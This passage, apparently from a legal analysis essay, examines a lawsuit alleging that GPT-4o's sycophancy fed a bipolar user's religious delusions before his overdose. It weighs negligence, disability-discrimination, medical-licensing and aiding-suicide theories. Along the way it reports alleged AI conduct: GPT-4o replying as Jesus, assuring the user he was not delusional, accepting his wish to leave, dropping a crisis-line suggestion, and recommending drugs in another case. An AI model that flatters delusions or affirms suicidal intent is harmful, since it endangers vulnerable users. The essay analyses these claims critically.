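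Even if OpenAI did block copyright requests reliably, that would show only that it could identify one kind of request and act on it. A developing delusion is much harder to identify. A request for the full text of a novel usually reveals the problem in a single message, and software can compare the output with the book. On 16 February, Lines asked whether Mormon scripture calls Christ the son of man, which any student of religion might ask. The question looks ominous only alongside his diagnosis, the incident on the plane and what he wrote two weeks later. Mistakes also matter more with delusions, because a believer whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as psychotic has good reason to be upset, while a user who can't get some song lyrics has lost very little.

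So I doubt the copyright comparison shows that OpenAI could have detected a delusion as it developed, but Lines may not need to show that. By 1 March he had named the delusion himself, and on 22 March he told GPT-4o to let him die. Recognising those messages is much more like recognising a request for a copyrighted book.

OpenAI's own moderation system is a better comparison. The lawyers say it scores every message in real time against set categories of risk and acts when a score passes a threshold. They also cite OpenAI's statement that it can send worrying conversations to trained staff, though that statement dates from August 2025. If discovery showed that the system gave Lines's messages high scores in March and did nothing, he would no longer need the copyright argument.

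### Negligence and the week of testing

Lines also pleads the design claim as negligence, which depends on OpenAI's conduct. Under strict liability, Tobriner wrote, the jury judges the product with hindsight, and a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. For negligence, the plaintiff must also prove that the defect was due to the defendant's carelessness, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025). The jury weighs what the company knew or should have known about the danger against the burden of preventing it, and Lines has to prove every point. In practice the two claims rely on much of the same evidence, and one appeal court even said in 1998 that they merge in design cases.

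The allegation that OpenAI rushed its safety testing fits most naturally under the negligence claim. According to the complaint, Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new version of Gemini on 14 May, and moved GPT-4o's launch from later in the year to 13 May. The lawyers say this left one week for safety testing, compared with more than six months for GPT-4, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted longer. They also say OpenAI sent out launch party invitations before testing had begun, and they quote an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

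If that is accurate, it looks bad for OpenAI. But some of the supporting quotations may be about other models. The lawyers quote one tester who called the cut in testing time "reckless", and another who said that testers of GPT-4 had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Both remarks come from a *Financial Times* article of April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, when OpenAI was testing newer models.

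The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024) include the rule that a failure to test cannot injure anyone by itself. So Lines must also show that proper testing would have revealed the danger, and that a reasonable company would then have fixed it. Six months of testing might have revealed the danger if the testers had held long conversations with a simulated manic user, but it might have made no difference to Lines if they had spent the time on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

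The rushed testing also came before the November and January updates that Lines's lawyers link to his change in behaviour, and they make no specific allegation about how OpenAI tested those updates. The testing of the January update probably matters more to this case than the testing before launch.

The rushed launch could still affect how much money Lines is awarded. He is seeking punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, and his lawyers argue that OpenAI acted with "conscious disregard" for vulnerable users' safety. Evidence that Altman overruled his safety staff would be much more relevant to that accusation than to whether GPT-4o's design was defective.

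### What Lines is asking for

Lines wants compensation for his pain and suffering and for economic losses, including medical bills, as well as punitive damages, interest and legal costs. The complaint leaves the amounts to be decided at trial. It asks for judgment against all four defendants "jointly and severally", which would let him collect all of a shared award from any one of them.

He also wants an injunction that would require OpenAI to:

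- end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods;
- build in refusals, which users can't get around, for questions about those methods;
- display prominent warnings about psychological dependence;
- stop marketing ChatGPT to consumers without suitable safety disclosures; and
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers make a more drastic demand that is missing from the final list. They ask for the deletion of models and training data built without appropriate safeguards from conversations with Lines and other vulnerable users.

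The lawyers request the injunction under the Unfair Competition Law claim, not the product claims, so winning on design defect alone might bring Lines only money. The injunction's terms also don't match what happened to him very well. None deals directly with sycophancy or delusions, and in the quoted chats he never asks about suicide methods. GPT-4o could have complied with the first two terms and still given him the same reply on 1 March. An automatic cut-off might have stopped the conversation on 28 March, but it would have left him alone after an overdose unless ChatGPT had first urged him to call for help, which the terms don't require.

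## The argument that ChatGPT failed disabled users

None of the terms in that injunction is specifically for disabled people, even though Lines's lawyers presented his suit as one about disability. In the complaint, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel argue that OpenAI knew people with serious mental illnesses were using ChatGPT, and knew GPT-4o was riskier for them than for other users, but still offered everyone the same model "without modification, accommodation, or warning". They argue that most customers got a useful chatbot, while Lines got one that was inferior and dangerous because of his disability.

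The reasoning resembles the social model of disability, which attributes much of disability to badly designed surroundings. A flight of steps, for example, keeps out wheelchair users even though it is the same for every visitor. The lawyers likewise describe Memory, sycophancy and GPT-4o's human-like manner as "barriers" that disproportionately harmed disabled users, even though OpenAI marketed them as improvements for everybody. They add that about 3% of American adults, or 6 to 8 million people, have bipolar disorder, so OpenAI had every reason to expect customers like Lines.

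### What OpenAI knew by March 2025

The lawyers allege that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" that its product posed heightened risks to people with mental health disorders. Most of their evidence for this dates from after the overdose. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards sometimes failed because ChatGPT underestimated how serious a situation was. That October, it published estimates of how many users show signs of mania or suicidal planning.

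The lawyers also cite an October finding by OpenAI's expert evaluators, who judged only 27% of responses acceptable in challenging mental health conversations. The lawyers infer that GPT-4o was probably failing in about 73% of critical conversations. But the test used difficult conversations, so it can't show how often a model fails in general, and the lawyers themselves say the tested models were newer than the one Lines was using in March.

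The lawyers cite research that OpenAI published on 21 March 2025, the day GPT-4o first replied to Lines as Jesus. They say it linked emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness and isolation, especially among users who form attachments easily. This correlation may arise because lonely people are more likely to confide in a chatbot. The research also concerned loneliness, not mania, though the lawyers say isolation can worsen bipolar disorder and may precede a manic episode. That is plausible, but it falls well short of showing that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was dangerous to people with the disorder.

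They also accuse OpenAI of doing nothing to study the effect on people with mental health disorders, which is in tension with the claim of actual knowledge. This hardly matters for negligence, because Lines need only show that OpenAI should have known, and a failure to investigate an obvious risk can help prove that. It matters more for punitive damages, because Lines would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI consciously disregarded the danger. That is harder to prove if OpenAI never examined the danger.

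### A discrimination argument without a discrimination claim

The Unruh Act is California's main law against discrimination by businesses. It entitles people, whatever their disability, to "full and equal accommodations, advantages, facilities, privileges, or services" in businesses "of every kind whatsoever" (quoted in *Munson v. Del Taco*, Supreme Court of California, 2009). Lines's lawyers write that OpenAI denied him "full and equal advantages, privileges, and services" because of his disability, and that California law requires "businesses of all kinds" to consider disabled people.

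The echo is almost certainly deliberate, but the lawyers never name the Unruh Act, and none of their seven claims is for disability discrimination. They could easily have cited the Act in their Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law lets a plaintiff sue over business practices that break other laws. That claim relies instead on the crime of aiding suicide and the rules on medical licensing.

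Some of the disability language is lightly revised from an earlier complaint. In June 2026, three weeks before Lines sued, the same two organisations and the firm Susman Godfrey wrote Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) for the mother of Alice Carrier. Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships. She died by suicide in July 2025. The lawyers describe her disorder as "a condition particularly susceptible to emotional dysregulation". In the matching sentence about Lines, they changed "condition" to "disability", and elsewhere they changed "mental health challenges" to "mental health disabilities". The Lines complaint also has several pages about disabled users, so the argument doesn't rest only on the changed wording.

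Although the lawyers bring no discrimination claim, they incorporate those pages into every claim they do bring. The pages are most useful for negligence, because it is easier to argue that a careful company would have planned for bipolar disorder and its religious delusions if the disorder is common and the delusions are well known. The same facts help Lines under the risk-benefit test, because they make the harm look more likely. The lawyers also say that OpenAI's treatment of disabled users "adds to the egregiousness" of its conduct, which is an argument for punitive damages.

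But the disability argument could weaken Lines's case under the consumer-expectations test. His lawyers call GPT-4o "uniquely dangerous" to him because of his disability, which makes it easier for OpenAI to compare his injury to an allergic reaction.

### What a discrimination claim would need

A plaintiff who wins an Unruh Act claim recovers actual damages, which could be large for Lines after his hospital stay and rehabilitation. The jury can add up to three times the actual damages. The minimum is $4,000 for each offence, and the defendant may also have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

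Discrimination would be hard to prove. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), tenants challenged a landlord's minimum-income rule because it hurt women more. The state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must prove intentional discrimination, not just an unequal effect. One of its reasons was that the Act exempts standards that apply equally to everyone.

*Munson* established an exception. Kenneth Munson, who uses a wheelchair, visited a Del Taco restaurant in San Bernardino and found the restroom doorway too narrow. Del Taco argued that he had no evidence of intent. The Supreme Court of California held that he didn't need any, because the restaurant had breached the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the federal law that requires businesses open to the public to remove barriers where they can do so easily. In 1992, California's legislature had made any breach of the ADA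 a breach of the Unruh Act too. The same bill extended the Unruh Act to mental disability, so Lines's bipolar disorder would not in itself be an obstacle.

The exception matters because a private plaintiff who sues a business under the federal law alone can get an injunction but no damages. By combining the two statutes, a disabled Californian can get damages without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Munson and Del Taco had agreed on damages of $12,000.

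ChatGPT probably falls outside that exception. The relevant part of the ADA covers "places of public accommodation", and courts disagree about whether a business that exists only online is a place. In *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash* (2022), a blind man sued over a website that sells cleaning products. The California Court of Appeal held that the ADA doesn't cover a retail website with no connection to a physical space. OpenAI has offices, but people don't visit them to use ChatGPT. *A Court Calls Out Congress & the DOJ*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling conflicts with the US Department of Justice's long-standing interpretations. Federal appeals courts are also split on whether the ADA covers online-only businesses, according to JD Supra's *Online Only Retailers Have a New Defense*.

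The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund and its allies tried to get *Martinez* overturned. In their *Amicus Letter in Support of Petition for Review* (2022), they urged California's Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the lower court had let recent federal rulings narrow a state statute, contrary to the legislature's intentions. The letter is about websites, but a ruling that accepted its argument would have made a claim against a chatbot company much easier to bring.

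The Second Appellate District decided *Martinez*, and its published rulings bind every trial judge in the state. But the Superior Court of California named the First Appellate District as the reviewing court for the coordinated proceeding, and the First District is free to disagree with the Second. If Lines is part of that proceeding and adds a discrimination claim, he could lose in the trial court and still have a respectable argument on appeal.

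Without a breach of the ADA, Lines would have to prove intentional discrimination. ChatGPT's being an online service would not prevent the claim. *White v. Square* (2019) concerned a payment company whose terms barred bankruptcy lawyers. The California Supreme Court held that someone who visits a website intending to use the service, and finds terms that exclude him, can sue under the Unruh Act without signing up. But Square's terms explicitly excluded those lawyers, whereas Lines had a paid account. Kelley Drye's *California Appellate Court Holds in Favor of a Digital-Only Retailer* adds that the *Martinez* judges also refused to infer intentional discrimination from a company's operating a website that blind people could not use. Launching GPT-4o despite knowing it was riskier for people with bipolar disorder would be callous, but it would not show that OpenAI intended to treat them worse.

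His lawyers probably left out the discrimination claim because they expected to lose it on demurrer. They give up little, since they can still put the disability evidence before a jury through their other claims, and they may ask to add a discrimination claim later if discovery produces stronger evidence.

### Can a product that is the same for everyone discriminate?

Under the ADA, treating every customer the same can still be discrimination. Del Taco's doorway was the same width for everyone, but Munson complained that he could not get through it. Lines, by contrast, had no trouble getting into ChatGPT and, by his account, used it far too much. His lawyers therefore have to argue that OpenAI denied him a *safe* version of the service.

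The argument has some merit, since people can hardly enjoy a service equally if it injures them and not others, but accepting it would extend the law a long way. A video game with flashing scenes is more dangerous to people with photosensitive epilepsy than to other players. If the maker knows this and doesn't warn them, a player who is injured can sue for failure to warn. Treating the same omission as discrimination would turn many injuries to people with medical conditions into civil rights cases, with triple damages available. Most judges would want clearer instructions from the legislature before allowing such claims.

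Matthew Bergman, one of Lines's lawyers, made a more promising version of the argument in Tech Justice Law's press release. "OpenAI didn't just ignore Michael's disability — it used it against him," he said. He meant that after Lines disclosed his diagnosis, ChatGPT used it to draw him into more harmful conversations. If so, OpenAI would have treated Lines differently from other users because he was disabled, which is much closer to what the Unruh Act forbids.

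But there is little evidence for this. None of the replies that the lawyers quote in the text of the complaint mentions bipolar disorder, and the clearest uses of Lines's history came after the overdose. To prove Bergman's version, Lines would need records of what Memory had stored, when it supplied the diagnosis to the model, and how the replies changed as a result. He would also need evidence that somebody at OpenAI wanted the system to exploit diagnoses, because a model that personalises every reply may exploit them without anyone intending it.

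Bergman's accusation is also hard to reconcile with the complaint's main disability argument. Lawyers can plead inconsistent theories, and often have to before discovery, but Lines's lawyers will eventually have to decide whether to argue that OpenAI wronged him by treating him like everyone else or by treating him differently.

### The claim to be first

In the same press release, Tech Justice Law calls the Lines complaint the first against OpenAI that "details the specific risks posed to members of the disabled community". This claim is about the complaint's content, and Lines was not the first disabled person to sue OpenAI. Days later, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) put the claim more loosely, describing the complaint as reportedly the first to focus on OpenAI's impact on the disabled community.

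| User | Suit filed | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Irwin | November 2025 | Autism; no psychiatric history |
| John Jacquez | January 2026 | Schizoaffective disorder, diagnosed years earlier |
| Darian DeCruise | January 2026 | Bipolar disorder, diagnosed after the alleged harm |
| Alice Carrier (suit by her mother) | June 2026 | Borderline personality disorder, diagnosed at school |

Jacquez's case is the closest to Lines's, and he made much of the same argument six months earlier. Both men were 34 when they sued, and both had suffered a traumatic brain injury. Jacquez later developed schizoaffective disorder, which combines symptoms of psychosis with those of a mood disorder. Dupré reports in *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years* that he had been in hospital three times before he encountered ChatGPT but had been stable since 2019. He told her that in those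 earlier episodes he noticed his delusional thoughts and sought treatment, but he didn't when GPT-4o was agreeing with him. His lawyers accuse OpenAI of failing to warn users about foreseeable psychological risks, and he says he "never would've touched the program" if he had known about them.

Irwin's case shows how little the earlier lawyers relied on disability. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025), they introduce him as a "highly functioning man on the autism spectrum", then describe his breakdown without mentioning his autism again. They do accuse ChatGPT of preying on his "vulnerabilities". He came to believe he had found a way to travel faster than light, sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours and spent 63 days in hospital. Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time'*, also reported that he had no previous diagnosis of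 mental illness.

DeCruise, a college student in Georgia, claims that GPT-4o convinced him he was a prophet. According to the OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026), he alleges that this led to psychosis and a bipolar diagnosis. He may therefore be a disabled plaintiff now, but he could not have told ChatGPT about a disorder nobody had yet diagnosed.

The lawyers' narrow claim is probably true. The Lines complaint argues at length about disability, and the accounts of these earlier suits don't describe a similar argument. Even if the lawsuit is the first framed this way, Lines isn't necessarily the first user like him to report such harm.

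### What protection could cost disabled users

Lines belongs to the group he wants OpenAI to protect. His statement in the press release begins "We are all vulnerable to OpenAI's neglect" and says the danger is far greater for the more than 80 million people worldwide with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Because he makes this argument himself, it would be patronising to dismiss it as something lawyers have decided on behalf of disabled people.

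But protection can also harm people, especially when others choose it for them. In 1972 Robert Perske, who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, argued that removing every risk from someone's life can remove their dignity. Disability advocates still use his phrase "dignity of risk".

Some of what Lines's lawyers want would invite that objection. They argue that GPT-4o should have flagged a user with "a stated history of bipolar disorder" who made grandiose claims for several weeks, and that abnormal religious preoccupation called for immediate intervention, especially alongside other signs of distress. To do this, OpenAI would have to store the diagnosis and check later messages against it, yet the lawyers also object that it built a "psychiatric profile" of Lines. They could answer that they object to how OpenAI used the information. Even so, some users would not want any company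 to check their prayers for signs of mania. They could stop mentioning their diagnosis, and the safeguard would then fail.

What happens after an alert matters at least as much. When GPT-4o suggested a crisis line to Alice Carrier, she replied that such services "call the cops on you or hang up on you". GPT-4o dropped the suggestion and agreed that calling one could feel dangerous. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel blame OpenAI for that reply, and for never alerting her family or a crisis provider. Her fear of the police was not irrational. Dupré mentions Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, whom police shot dead during a crisis that followed heavy use of ChatGPT. But Lines is alive because someone asked for a wellness check. GPT-4o could have acknowledged Carrier's fear and still helped her reach a friend or a doctor.

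The simplest precaution for OpenAI would be to close the accounts of people who seem unwell. One plaintiff has already asked for something similar. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a woman asked the San Francisco court to cut her former boyfriend off from ChatGPT and every other OpenAI product, and to make sure he had not opened new accounts. She alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions and helped him stalk her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Harassment is an obvious reason to cut off one user, but cutting off everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis would probably break the Unruh Act far more clearly than anything Lines alleges, because it would be intentional. Under *White v. Square*, a person with bipolar disorder could sue after reading the terms that excluded them.

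Exclusion would also deprive disabled people of something many of them find useful, as the plaintiffs' own histories show. Irwin spent two years using ChatGPT to write code, and also planned a family holiday with it. Carrier asked it how to stand up for herself at work, and Lines asked about remote jobs. For someone who struggles to leave the house or talk to colleagues, a chatbot may be worth having because it is always available and has a warm manner, although Lines's lawyers call both qualities dangerous. Jacquez told Dupré that he wanted GPT-4o off the market entirely, but other users valued it enough that their complaints got it restored in August 2025.

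The safeguards in Lines's proposed injunction avoid most of these problems because they would apply to everybody. His lawyers write in the press release that the missing "baseline protections" would have protected all consumers, including disabled people. Designers call this approach universal design, and it suits these cases better than special treatment for people with a diagnosis. Irwin had no psychiatric history to disclose, and DeCruise's diagnosis came too late, so a safeguard that depended on a stored diagnosis would not have protected either of them.

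## The claims about medical advice, aiding suicide and Altman's personal role

Lines is seeking safeguards for everyone through his unfair competition claim, in which his lawyers accuse OpenAI of encouraging suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, and Altman of mishandling safety work that he had personally taken over. These claims are the least convincing part of the case, but none of them requires ChatGPT to be a product, so Lines could still pursue them if the court finds that it isn't one.

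### Practising medicine without a licence

California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for anyone's physical or mental condition without a valid medical certificate. Offenders face a fine of up to $10,000 and can go to jail. "Person" in that part of the code includes corporations, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 2030-2041* (2010), so being a corporation does not exempt OpenAI.

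Lines can't prosecute OpenAI himself, so his lawyers use negligence per se, a rule that presumes a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety statute. Ordinarily, Lines would have to persuade a jury that a careful company would have behaved differently. Under the presumption, the statute sets the standard, and OpenAI loses on that point unless it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. California's *Evidence Code section 669* sets four conditions for the presumption, and Lines has trouble meeting three of them.

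| What Lines must show | Who normally decides | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI broke the statute | Jury | GPT-4o never calls itself a doctor in the quoted replies |
| The breach caused his injury | Jury | The advice came after the overdose |
| The statute was meant to prevent this kind of harm | Judge | Licensing laws protect patients from bad treatment, not from religious delusions |
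| He belongs to the group the statute protects | Judge | Little, since the law protects anyone who seeks medical care |

Even if Lines gets the presumption, he still has to prove causation, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025). Under the same notes, negligence per se is a way of proving negligence, not a separate claim. OpenAI could therefore ask the judge to throw out the medical claim as a duplicate, although Lines could still try to use the presumption in his other negligence claims.

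The most obvious difficulty with the claim about medical advice is the timing of the advice. In the complaint, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel cite GPT-4o's explanation of Lines's nerve pain, its remark that pain might be a "good sign", and what it told him about his medication. GPT-4o gave those replies on 20 and 23 April 2025, more than three weeks after the overdose, so they can't have caused it.

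GPT-4o told Lines that chronic nerve pain sometimes just happens, and called it "an unpredictable diva". A patient who reads that might put off seeing a doctor. But Lines's lawyers don't allege that he missed an appointment, changed his medication or suffered further nerve damage, and they don't identify any medical error in the explanation. The pain may have come from the overdose rather than the advice, since lying unconscious for hours can injure nerves.

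They do allege that GPT-4o's replies revived his delusions and slowed his recovery by also telling him that his pain proved his divinity. That is plausible, but the harm would then come from religious flattery, which has little to do with medical licensing.

The lawyers would do better to look for medical advice that GPT-4o gave before the overdose. Lines had been asking it about pain and his general health since the autumn of 2024. Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers write that it created treatment plans for managing his bipolar disorder, but they don't quote one. If the logs contain a plan that told him to sleep less or skip his medication, the medical advice claim would become one of the most serious in the case.

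They could also argue that GPT-4o in effect diagnosed Lines, who has bipolar disorder, when it assured him on 23 March that he was not delusional. That was five days before the overdose, so this argument would avoid the timing problem. But a judge might hesitate to call it practising medicine, because the same reasoning would make it a crime for a friend to say "you're not crazy".

### Can the 2026 statute reach back?

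The other medical statute the lawyers cite, California's *Business and Professions Code section 4999.9*, looks better suited to a chatbot. It extends bans on the false use of medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids terms or phrases implying that a licensed human professional is providing an AI system's advice. However, it took effect on 1 January 2026, nine months after the overdose and two months after the last chat the lawyers quote.

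A plaintiff generally can't use a new statute to judge earlier conduct. In *Elsner v. Uveges*, a worker who had fallen from scaffolding relied at trial on state workplace safety rules. An amendment had opened those rules to plaintiffs like him, but it took effect in 2000, after his accident. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should not have used the rules to set the standard of care or shift the burden of proof. Lines's lawyers want to use section 4999.9 for both purposes.

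They could argue that section 4999.9 only clarified existing law. But the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which created the section, contains nothing to make it retroactive. The official summary also describes the bill as "expanding the scope of existing crimes", which is hard to reconcile with a mere clarification.

The facts don't fit the section very well either. In the quoted replies, GPT-4o claims to be Jesus but never claims to be a doctor. Lines's lawyers argue that giving medical advice implies having a licence. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* gives this argument some support, since it treats even clinical terminology as potentially misleading. But Lines says he believed that Jesus was speaking to him through GPT-4o, so it would be hard to persuade a jury that he mistook it for a licensed physician.

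The medical theory fits another case much better. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* announced a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. The two organisations that represent Lines filed it with a Yale Law School clinic. Nelson was a 19-year-old college student, and the complaint is dated 12 May 2026, seven weeks before Lines sued, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). His parents allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of drugs on the day of the overdose, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). If that is true, the advice came before the injury and concerned the substances involved in it.

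### Who encouraged suicide "deliberately"?

For the unfair competition claim, Lines's lawyers need a business practice that was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that OpenAI's was unlawful, they rely on the California Legislature's *Penal Code Section 401* (2024), under which anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" commits a felony. They say that GPT-4o did this by feeding Lines's delusions, posing as God and inviting him to "come home", and that a human would face prosecution for the same conduct. (In the exchange they quote, it was Lines who brought up coming home.)

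The lawyers overstate the criminal law when they compare GPT-4o with a human. *People v. Ryan N* (2001), a California Court of Appeal case, concerned a teenager who helped a suicidal acquaintance get the means for an overdose, gave them to her and, by her account, urged her to hurry. The court held that section 401 applies only when the person dies. Because she survived, he was guilty only of an attempt. Lines also survived, so a human in GPT-4o's position could not have committed the completed crime.

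Words alone usually aren't enough either. In the same case, the judges required that the defendant specifically intend the victim's death and take an active and direct part in bringing about the suicide. They drew on the California Court of Appeal's *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), in which the family of a 19-year-old who died by suicide while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music sued Osbourne and his record company. One of the family's claims relied on section 401. The appeal court upheld the dismissal of the whole case, partly on free speech grounds and partly because the alleged facts didn't show an intentional or negligent wrong.

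Lines has a better argument than McCollum's family did. Osbourne recorded the same songs for everyone, whereas GPT-4o was answering one man's messages about leaving his life. Its reply that Lines had made his choice was a response to his own request to leave "this timeline", which is much closer than a song to encouraging a particular suicide.

Intention is a bigger problem, because "deliberately" requires somebody to have meant Lines to die. GPT-4o generated the words, but criminal law doesn't treat a language model as a person who can form a guilty intention. OpenAI as a company can have an intention only through the people who run it and work for it. The lawyers don't allege that any employee knew who Lines was or read his messages before GPT-4o replied. Employees may have known that some users were suicidal and that GPT-4o tended to agree with people. That could make them careless or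 even reckless, but it wouldn't mean they intended a death, just as a carmaker that knows some drivers will crash doesn't intend the crashes.

The lawyers have a partial answer in California Civil Code section 1714.46(b), which bars a company that developed an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would stop OpenAI from blaming GPT-4o. But it doesn't establish the intention that section 401 requires, so the felony theory will probably fail.

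The unfair competition claim might survive without it. The lawyers also call OpenAI's conduct unfair, relying again on the medical licensing laws. And they call it fraudulent, alleging that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while knowing that its safeguards routinely failed. The fraud allegation is the most promising of these because it doesn't depend on anyone having wanted Lines to die. But it needs more detail, since the lawyers quote OpenAI's general statements about safety without alleging that Lines saw any of them before he subscribed.

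### A refund and an injunction

Winning this claim would bring Lines very little money. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff can get an injunction and restitution, the return of money the defendant took from him. For Lines, that money is his subscription fees, which would come to $280 for the fourteen months he lists at ChatGPT Plus's usual price of $20 a month. He has to seek compensation for his medical bills and suffering through his other claims.

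The refund matters mainly because it may give him standing to bring the unfair competition claim. Physical injury alone isn't enough, because Proposition 64, which California voters approved in 2004, requires a private plaintiff to have "lost money or property as a result of" the unfair competition, as the California Supreme Court's *Californians etc. v. Mervyns* explains.

Lines's subscription fees clearly count as money, but the phrase "as a result of" is a problem for the suicide theory. He subscribed in 2024, so nothing GPT-4o told him in March 2025 could have persuaded him to. A stronger argument would be that he would never have paid for ChatGPT if OpenAI had been honest about its dangers. If a judge accepted that, his $280 loss could support an injunction that changes ChatGPT for all users.

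### Did Altman take over the safety work?

The unfair competition claim is only against the OpenAI companies. The negligent undertaking claim is only against Altman.

A company's officer is personally liable for wrongs he commits himself or directs others to commit, but not for everything the company does. Lines brings the product and negligence claims against Altman on that basis. But an officer generally owes the duty to do his job well to the company, so an outsider who sues him for carelessness needs to show that he also owed a duty to people outside it.

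Negligent undertaking is one way to establish such a duty. The law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers, but someone who takes on a protective task has to perform it with reasonable care. Suppose a man sends a lifeguard home, saying he will watch the pool himself, and then falls asleep. He can be liable if his carelessness increased the swimmers' danger, or if he had taken over a duty that somebody else owed them. Lines's lawyers allege that Altman did both.

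The lawyers say OpenAI owed its users a duty to make ChatGPT safe and had given that work to internal teams, but that Altman then took charge to bring the launch forward. They say this left the teams only days to write, vet and test the Model Spec, which would normally take months. They describe the result as full of inconsistencies, with weaker instructions for steering users away from danger and only two banned topics. They don't name the two topics or quote the instructions.

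It's doubtful that this amounts to taking over. A chief executive who sets a launch date is doing his own job, not the safety staff's, even if he leaves them too little time. Lines's lawyers need evidence that Altman made safety decisions himself, such as which tests to drop. So far they mainly have the deadline and the allegation that he overruled his staff.

They also allege, "on information and belief", that nobody expected Altman to be mainly responsible for any of the safety work. Lawyers use that phrase for things they believe but don't know first-hand. The allegation is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the complaint, where they write that Altman, as chief executive, personally directed GPT-4o's safety policies. If safety was already part of his job, he didn't volunteer for it in the weeks before the launch. The lawyers can plead both versions, but evidence that he was always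 in control would help their ordinary negligence claims more than this one.

The lawyers' argument that Altman increased the danger is stronger, because on their account the safety teams would have had months if he had not changed the schedule. But Lines would still have to connect Altman's actions in May 2024 to an overdose in March 2025. The lawyers don't allege that Altman had any part in the updates to GPT-4o between those dates, and none of the faults they find in the Model Spec specifically concerns delusions.

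### "Sam's death" and other drafting slips

In the claim against Altman, the lawyers write that the rushed launch contributed to "Sam's death", but Lines's first name is Michael, and he is alive. They almost certainly mean Sam Nelson, and probably reused text from his parents' case.

The complaint shows other signs of reuse besides the "fatal injury" in the paragraph on jurisdiction. In the medical claim, the lawyers refer several times to "Plaintiffs", which would fit Nelson's two parents but not Lines, who is suing alone. They also include Lines, at 34, among the "young adults" whom OpenAI was likely to deceive. The first four claims appear in the same order in an even earlier complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in 2025.

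Other mistakes look like carelessness. The cover page has two claims numbered six, and the lawyers cite the wrong subsection of section 4999.9 for the words they quote. They argue that OpenAI doesn't qualify for an exemption that protects some unlicensed practitioners, but then write that OpenAI did *not* recommend stopping prescribed drugs or treat anyone in a way that risked serious harm. They presumably meant the opposite. In their closing list of remedies, they request damages only on the first four claims, though elsewhere they also request them on the medical and Altman claims.

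None of this is likely to affect the result. Judges read a complaint as a whole, and this one won't mislead OpenAI into thinking that Lines is dead. California lets plaintiffs amend a complaint once without permission if they act early enough, and judges usually allow later corrections. If OpenAI contests the case, the judge can also award remedies that are missing from the closing list, as long as they fit the case Lines has pleaded. Reusing text can also be sensible, because OpenAI's history and the launch of GPT-4o are the same in all these lawsuits.

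Reusing a legal theory that doesn't fit the new client causes more trouble than the mistaken reference to "Sam's death". The lawyers could quickly correct that reference, but to support the medical claim they would need to find harmful advice that GPT-4o gave Lines before 28 March.

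## OpenAI's defence

OpenAI has said little in public about Lines's lawsuit. When he sued, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company was reviewing the filing and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, de-escalate conversations and "guide people toward real-world support". No answer or demurrer is publicly known, so it is unclear which of his allegations OpenAI will dispute.

The spokesperson repeated, almost word for word, a sentence from OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which the company posted on the day it answered the Raine family's lawsuit. In both versions, the company describes what it does now and does not claim that GPT-4o guided Lines towards help in March 2025.

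OpenAI was just as guarded about Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his paranoia. It called the deaths heartbreaking but didn't address the merits of the suit, according to Fortune (2025). His case is probably the closest of these to Lines's, since he too was an adult with delusions. But in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the federal case over his death, OpenAI's March 2026 motion was about which court should go first. OpenAI argued that the case duplicated the coordinated state proceeding, Mealey's reported. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI can't use that argument against Lines, who sued in state court.

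*Raine v. OpenAI* is a better guide to how the company will defend itself, because there it had to respond to the allegations.

### "Not caused by ChatGPT"

In its answer in *Raine*, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats showed it was "not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers emphasised that Adam had told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

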